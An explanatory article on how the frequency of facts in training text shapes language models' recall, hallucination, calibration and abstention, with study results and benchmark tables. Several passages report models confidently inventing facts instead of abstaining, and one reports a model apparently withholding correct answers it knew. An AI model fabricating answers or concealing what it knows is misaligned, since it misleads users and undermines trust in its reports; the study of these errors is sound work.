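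This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, at least for common facts, though part of the drop may be because the second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps. The test provides little evidence about rare facts, because the first model already did badly on them and deleting their few documents could hardly make the answers worse.

### Larger models, more text or a search engine

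On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend to human accuracy. In their detailed analysis, they estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to reach it, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has, while their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example.

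Neither figure is a forecast for today's models. The largest BLOOM model is only about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the line assumes that developers would go on training larger models in the same way, but they now use far more text. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a 2026 study, tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which sources record several answers. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave the complete set of answers 5 per cent of the time on average, and the best one with over a trillion did so 52 per cent of the time. The test is different, so this result doesn't refute the extrapolation, but it does show large gains on obscure facts at around 10¹² parameters.

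In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues expected that training on five times as much text of the same kind would usually improve accuracy only slightly. Different collections of text also cover much the same facts. When the researchers ranked the trivia questions by number of relevant documents in each of five collections, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Adding another collection therefore mostly adds documents about facts that are already common.

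Giving the models text from Wikipedia worked better. The researchers first gave GPT-Neo models, an older open family, the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. The researchers then used BM25, a standard keyword search method, to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt. This also raised accuracy at every frequency, and most on rare facts, although the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact.

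### Shared passages and page views

In the same year, Mallen and colleagues independently published PopQA, a set of questions on about 11,000 entities, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each entity is. They too found that accuracy rises with popularity and that retrieval helps with obscure entities. Page views are easy to get even when a model's training text is secret, so many later researchers used them instead of counting mentions.

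Gottesman and colleagues tested page views as a substitute for counting mentions, using the models they had trained on their annotated copy of Wikipedia. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views did, and better than the number of passages that mention either one alone. The same was true for models trained on more than Wikipedia. Page views can differ from mention counts because a singer's page, for example, can attract many readers even if few passages name the singer's birthplace.

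Their models answered about 7 per cent of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66 per cent of those whose subject and answer often appear together. SmolLM-1.7B, a somewhat larger model trained on much more text, scored 15 per cent overall and 73 per cent on the frequent pairs. Its overall score is higher mostly because it recalls more rare facts. These facts are rare in Wikipedia, but the wider web may mention them more often.

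How often a fact is mentioned doesn't fully determine whether a model knows it. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. It learned about 8 per cent of the facts whose two entities were mentioned together in one to ten passages, and forgot about 5 per cent of those with more than 1,000 such passages. Wording may explain some of this. Among facts with more than 1,000 passages, the model did better when more of the passages named both entities, instead of calling one of them "he" or "the 47th president".

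### Whether size helps with rare facts

Results from two sets of small models appear to be opposite. Gottesman and colleagues compared models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate on facts with at least 100 shared passages, but size made little difference on facts with fewer.

Christoph and colleagues trained eight models on Wikipedia, a small and a medium one for each of four network designs. The small ones had about 200 million parameters and the medium ones about 400 million. Here size helped with the rarer facts and had no consistent effect on the common ones:

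| Design | Under 1,024 sentences, small | Under 1,024 sentences, medium | 1,024 or more, small | 1,024 or more, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

The two studies probably disagree less than they appear to, because they counted mentions and tested models differently. Christoph and colleagues counted shared sentences, while Gottesman and colleagues counted longer passages, so a fact with 50 shared sentences could easily have more than 100 shared passages. Christoph and colleagues had each model rank a list of possible answers, where a slight preference for the right one is enough to score. Gottesman and colleagues required the model to produce the answer itself. A larger model may learn a rare fact well enough to favor the right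 answer in a ranking, but not well enough to produce it.

Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve to their results. The chance that a model ranks the right answer first, after x sentences that mention both entities, is

1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where α measures how efficiently the model learns. It ranges from 0.084 for the small GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the medium Llama model. For the latter, the curve gives 12 per cent with no mentions, 19 per cent with one, 34 per cent with ten and 49 per cent with 100. One mention therefore adds about seven points, though counts this low are unreliable. The curve also fits badly at the top. At 1,000 mentions it gives 62 per cent, but the medium Llama model scored 85 per cent on facts with 1,024 or more.

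### The same facts in twelve languages

Several studies compare the answers of OLMo models with counts in their training text, Dolma. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model about 1,197 facts in each of twelve languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both of its names in that language.

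The correlation between the logarithm of the frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. This describes the overall trend and is less informative about any single fact. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether each answer would be correct by assuming that the model knows a fact if it appears in at least a certain number of documents. With the best threshold for each language, this rule was right 60 to 84 per cent of the time.

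In English, the best threshold was 108 documents, and the rule's predictions were right 82 per cent of the time. But the model answered about 80 per cent of the English questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would have been almost as accurate. Most of the English facts in this set were frequent, so differences in frequency could explain little of the variation in the model's accuracy.

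In other languages, the model often correctly answered questions about facts that rarely appeared. In Catalan, it correctly answered 384 questions about facts below the threshold of 2,506 documents. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English. They found that the model's representations of these questions were closer to those of their English versions than was the case for questions about rare facts that it got wrong. Many cases concerned continents or religions, where there are few possible answers, so lucky guesses probably account for some of them.

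### Which name comes first

Counting mentions treats a fact as one item, but a model may get it right in only one direction. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the footballer Diego Maradona and his lesser-known brother Raul. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model accepted that Diego has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

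A larger test used pairs in which one name appears at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other at most 1,000 times. The researchers asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model yes-or-no questions about each pair in both orders. For marriages, the model answered yes 71 per cent of the time when the famous spouse came first and 45 per cent when the obscure spouse did. The gap was smaller for siblings, at 79 and 68 per cent, and absent for places that border each other. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference in any of the four relations tested.

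He and colleagues suggest that famous people are usually the subject of the sentence, so a model's training text mostly states the fact in that order. This is plausible, but because all the statements tested were true, a model that was just more likely to answer yes when it recognised the name that comes first would produce the same gap.

### A threshold inside the model

Frequency also affects how a model stores facts. Inside the network, a list of numbers represents each name. For some relations, a single formula turns the numbers s for any subject into the numbers o for its answer:

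o ≈ W s + b

Here W is a matrix and b is a list of numbers, both fixed for the relation. If the relation is "plays the instrument", the same W and b map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. Researchers call this a linear representation. They test it by editing the numbers for Miles Davis according to the formula and checking whether the model then outputs "guitar".

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, applied this test to factual relations in two OLMo models and an older model, GPT-J. The success rate of the edits correlated with how often subjects and answers appear together (0.82). It exceeded 90 per cent once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.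 The stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold made no difference.

These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, not the number of mentions a model needs to answer correctly. A model can also know facts without storing them in this form. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the edits worked only 44 per cent of the time.

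### Rare words and rare facts

In *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase (2026) tested whether models' grammar fails on rare words, as it should if models did badly with anything rare. They replaced the ordinary words in pairs such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man" with rare ones, producing "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator". They then checked which sentence in each pair a model assigned a higher probability.

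The study tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The common replacements occur roughly 4 to 100 times per million words of general English, and the rarest 16 to 100 times per billion. Using the rarest words instead of the common ones made the sentences much less probable but reduced accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Replacing words at all had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from about 80 per cent on the original sentences to 73–75 per cent with common replacements, probably because the new sentences are odd.

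Much smaller models struggle more. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, tested models with about 125 million parameters, trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. They used words from the models' own training text, including words that appear there only once. This is how far average accuracy fell, in percentage points, from the most frequent words to the rarest:

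| What the test checks | Example of a wrong sentence | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "The boat is sleeping on the mat" | 32 | 29 |
| Form of the word | "He couldn't sleeping last night" | 20 | 18 |
| Agreement | "The strategists analyzes" | 13 | 8 |

The two studies also differ in how rare their words are. In a trillion words of text, even the rarest words used by White and Arase would appear at least 16,000 times, so they are not comparable to monofacts. The smaller study comes closer to testing what a model learns from one exposure. In that study, accuracy stayed above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even on words seen once.

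Agreement suffers least because a model learns from thousands of other nouns that "those" goes with a plural. To apply this rule to "procurator", it only has to recognise that the noun is singular, which the ending and a single sentence can show. More text containing other words makes the rule more reliable, and Algayres and colleagues found that a word with a given number of occurrences was easier for models trained on 100 million words than for those trained on 10 million.

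A word's meaning is more arbitrary, but one sentence using the word still rules out a lot. Someone who has read that a "blick" slept on a windowsill can tell that blicks probably don't sail. A fact such as a person's date of birth is the extreme case, because it can't be inferred from other people's birthdays.

Many real questions require both reasoning and facts. In *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) took existing questions, such as whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president, and replaced the well-known people with obscure ones. The reasoning stays the same, which in this example means only comparing two terms of office. But the models they tested, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, often invented facts they didn't know instead of declining to answer.

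### Confidence and types of error

Most of these studies record only whether a model's top answer was right, so a wrong answer given a probability of 2 per cent scores the same as one given 98 per cent. A model can therefore have low accuracy on rare facts and still be well calibrated. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, a 2026 study of calibration on factual statements, measured confidence in several ways. With the best measure for each model, all models above 1 billion parameters had an average calibration error of 0.1 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

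There is some evidence that models are easier to mislead about rare facts. Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. The model was more likely to repeat the false answer if the subject and the true answer rarely appeared together in training. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern for single tokens in LLaDA, a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right. Its average confidence rose from 0.68 for rare tokens to 0.88 for the most frequent. This result is about tokens rather than facts, and a common token such as "the" is easy to predict anyway.

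A model's confidence is a poor guide to how often a fact appeared in its training text. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often names appeared in that text from the probability the model assigned to the right answer and from its accuracy. On held-out relations, their estimates were hardly better than guessing the average frequency. A system that decides when to abstain therefore can't simply use the model's probability to tell whether a fact is rare or common.

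Some errors may come from common facts crowding out rare ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge, and hallucination increases with the logarithm of the popular item's frequency. On this account, accuracy depends on how common the competing answer is as well as how rare the right one is.

Rarity seems to matter very little for some other errors. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked recent models for the code numbers of medical concepts and counted how often they invented one. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, so models invented codes only slightly more often for rarer concepts. However, the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a condition that doctors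 often record may have a code that seldom appears on the web.

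## How deployed models handle obscure questions

Companies seldom disclose what text they trained their chatbots on, so outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in that text. Researchers instead ask these models obscure questions, assuming that facts few people know also appear in few texts.

On average, it is reasonable to infer from a model's answers how often its training text mentioned a fact, since studies of open models found that accuracy rises with the number of mentions. The inference is unreliable for any single question. A model may answer wrongly because its training text never stated the fact, because it saw the fact once and didn't retain it, or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. It may answer correctly because the fact is more widely published than it seems, or because the test question itself was in the training text. Testing a chatbot on obscure questions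 can show how often it misleads people who ask them, but nobody can work out a monofact rate from the results.

Test makers also select questions for difficulty, which isn't the same as rarity. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. According to its paper *AA-Omniscience*, a language model wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company dropped questions that had become too easy. It keeps some of the remaining questions private, and 86 models scored almost the same on both sets, so few models seem to have gained from seeing the public questions in advance.

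### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than abstaining earns.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for a guess is

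p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The last column below uses a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for the 60 per cent guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

Even a penalty of a hundredth of a point for a wrong answer would make guessing birthdays at random a losing strategy. But in their 2026 article proving the theorem about singletons, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from four leading public rankings and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of ten. The suggested score in its instructions is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations.

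Kalai and colleagues argue that developers select models and training methods by scores that reward guessing, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules, so they can't tell how much of the guessing this explains.

They do show how accuracy can favour the less reliable of two models. They put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions, to two small OpenAI models, first as written and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would earn credit:

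| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

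GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Before it was told to guess, 43 per cent of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered another 62 per cent of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9 per cent of the extra answers were right.

### Answering twice

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four larger models. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if not, "I don't know". Accuracy fell for all four models, but errors fell more. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty:

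| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for every model. It also requires three model calls instead of one.

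The remaining errors are more consistent than the even guessing assumed in the theory. If a model spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, two answers would agree only once in 365 times. About a third of the errors remained for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already abstained on a third of the questions. In these cases the model judged that its two answers were the same, and the answer was wrong. It may have confused two people with similar names or learned a mistake that several websites repeat. Sampling more answers won't catch these errors if the model makes them every time.

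The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, an approach they call an open rubric. With a stated penalty of one point per error, answering twice raised all four models' average scores, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

Accuracy also rose when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, but by only one or two points and with a different method. In that case, the researchers had the model pick the better answer when its answers disagreed, instead of abstaining. The result therefore shows that a system given the scoring rule can use its second answer to abstain when errors are penalized and to improve its guess when they aren't. It doesn't show that abstaining can raise plain accuracy.

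Caution also helps when the prompt doesn't mention a penalty. Under a hidden one-point penalty, answering twice raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and helped the other three models too. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust. Grok 4, answering once, scored 0.02 with the penalty hidden and 0.22 with it stated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be, so tests without stated rules are closer to ordinary use.

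### What post-training changes

Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, but this doesn't teach it the answers. When told to guess, the two small OpenAI models scored within two points of each other, so they seem to know about the same number of answers. GPT-5-mini's far lower error rate on the plain questions came mostly from abstaining. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

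Abstaining can also hide knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37 per cent of the plain questions correctly, and 46 per cent when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. It had apparently been withholding correct answers to about one question in eleven, though some of these may have been lucky guesses.

OpenAI's 2023 chart for GPT-4 and later tests by Nakkiran and colleagues both linked post-training to worse calibration. Tests that state a penalty for wrong answers provide newer evidence about finished models. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure, and a score below zero means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty of nine points, at least 90 per cent of its answers should be right. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero at both penalties when they answered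 once, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

All four models were therefore overconfident in deciding when to answer. The test doesn't show where the overconfidence came from, because Kalai and colleagues had no base models for comparison, and a model might have well-calibrated probabilities but fail to use them when deciding whether to abstain.

A model's stated confidence can also be far off. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, every model with a published score in mid-2025 got fewer than 30 per cent right, and most had calibration errors above 70 per cent. Good calibration doesn't require correct answers, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and states zero confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

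### Scores at the end of 2026

The current version of Artificial Analysis's test reports three scores, and each treats abstentions differently:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly, including partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

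According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two means that it answered about 12 per cent of all questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21 per cent correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions to which it gave a wrong answer, was about 57 per cent.

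Google's Gemini 4 is much more cautious. Two versions, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent, so they answered at most 4 per cent of all questions wrongly. But they also answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Neither version beat the third-highest net score of 64, so given how few errors they made, their accuracy was at most about 66 per cent.

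Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted three, Fable 5.2's score would drop from 67 to 43, while a model that answered half the questions correctly and 2 per cent wrongly, which also gives a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, would score 44.

A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, ranked third with a rate of 8 per cent. Artificial Analysis found that another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the earlier set of questions, at 1 per cent.

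OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra isn't among the top three on any of the scores. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports that developers who tried the model found it hallucinated more, but their impressions are no substitute for a test with a fixed set of questions. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the previous version, lists one test. It used cases that users had flagged, which aren't a representative sample of obscure questions. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

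Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. The table follows the most accurate model at three points in 2026, using accuracy and net scores from Artificial Analysis to calculate the last two columns:

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
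|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, early autumn | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The last row comes from the harder set of questions, so the table understates the progress. Most of the fall in wrong answers came from answering more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 had answered wrongly as often as GPT-5.5 when it didn't have the right answer, it would have been wrong on 18 per cent of all questions, about half of GPT-5.5's 37 per cent. The remaining six points of the fall came from declining to answer more often in those cases.

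Accuracy and the ability to avoid wrong answers don't always improve together. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release in June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. Anthropic reports in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

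Current models do better on some tests. Martin Monperrus, a researcher in Sweden, checked what 29 models wrote about his life and found no false statements from several of them, including the GPT-5 family (Monperrus, 2026). Yet GPT-5 answered 44 per cent of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. One biography is a small sample, and a researcher with many publications probably appears on far more web pages than most private citizens.

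### Disputed facts with little exposure

Accuracy scores count only one answer to each question as right, but sources sometimes disagree about a fact. ElephantBench, the question set in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tests whether models can give both versions. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August.

To find such cases, the researchers applied a standard quality filter to a public collection of web pages and kept the pages it rejected, reasoning that developers are unlikely to give these pages extra weight in training. They used language models to compare pages on related subjects, find pairs that contradicted each other, and write questions about 4,127 of the contradictions. A program then searched the web for independent, authoritative support for both answers, and people made the final checks. After this screening, 1,094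 of the 8,254 candidate questions remained.

Mother Teresa is hardly obscure. In cases like hers the rare item is the second date, so the test is partly about whether a model retains an uncommon version of a fact alongside the common one. These are the results for some of the 32 models, which had no access to search:

| Model | Both answers | Only one answer | No right answer, or a wrong one included |
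|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.1% | 49.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The last column combines abstentions with false answers, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The strongest models almost always gave at least one recorded answer. This suggests that they have learned a lot from rarely read pages, or that the same facts also appear on better-known pages.

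The researchers counted how many documents in their collection supported each answer. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the counts vary between questions) in support for the more common answer was associated with a 10-point fall in complete failures. The same increase for the rarer answer was associated with a 15-point rise in the share of responses that included both answers. Exposure to the more common answer therefore seems to help a model learn something about the fact, but not about the disagreement. These are associations, and the researchers acknowledge that their collection may differ from the models' training data.

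Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete responses by 14 percentage points. Reasoning adds no facts to the model, so it had presumably stored some of the rarer answers but left them out of its replies without reasoning. For the smallest Qwen models, reasoning slightly lowered the share. In two cases the researchers examined, a model's reasoning identified one version as the consensus, and its response left out the other. For 206 questions, no model gave both answers.

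Completeness also varied widely by subject. Averaged over all the models, 39 per cent of responses about people, organisations and events were complete, compared with 12 per cent for government and civic affairs and 6 per cent for consumer products. As the researchers suggest, prices and vote counts probably get fewer mentions than famous people.

### What web search can reach

The early retrieval experiments with Wikipedia found that looking things up helped most with rare facts, and many deployed chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Google's FACTS benchmark tests models on factual questions with and without search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these accuracy scores:

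| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't precisely measure what search adds. But with search, the gap between the best and worst model shrinks from 46 points to 11, as expected if models that have memorised different amounts can find the same pages. Claude Opus 4.5's low score without search may partly reflect its abstentions, since accuracy counts them as failures. Even with search, the models failed on 16 to 27 per cent of the questions.

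Search makes the number of mentions in the training text matter less. If the woman's obituary is on a local newspaper's website, a chatbot that finds it can answer from that one page, even if the model retained nothing from seeing it once in training or the page went online after training ended. The chatbot still has to decide to search, find the right page and check that it is about the right woman.

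A search engine can't find a date of birth that was never published, or records that exist only on paper or behind a login the chatbot doesn't have. When a search finds nothing, the model must again either guess or abstain, and a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing.

Search also can't correct an error in the only available source. If the obituary misprints the date, the chatbot will repeat the error and may link to the newspaper, which makes the answer look more trustworthy. When sources disagree, the answer may depend on which page the search returns first. A careful system could report both dates for Mother Teresa, but only if it found both pages.
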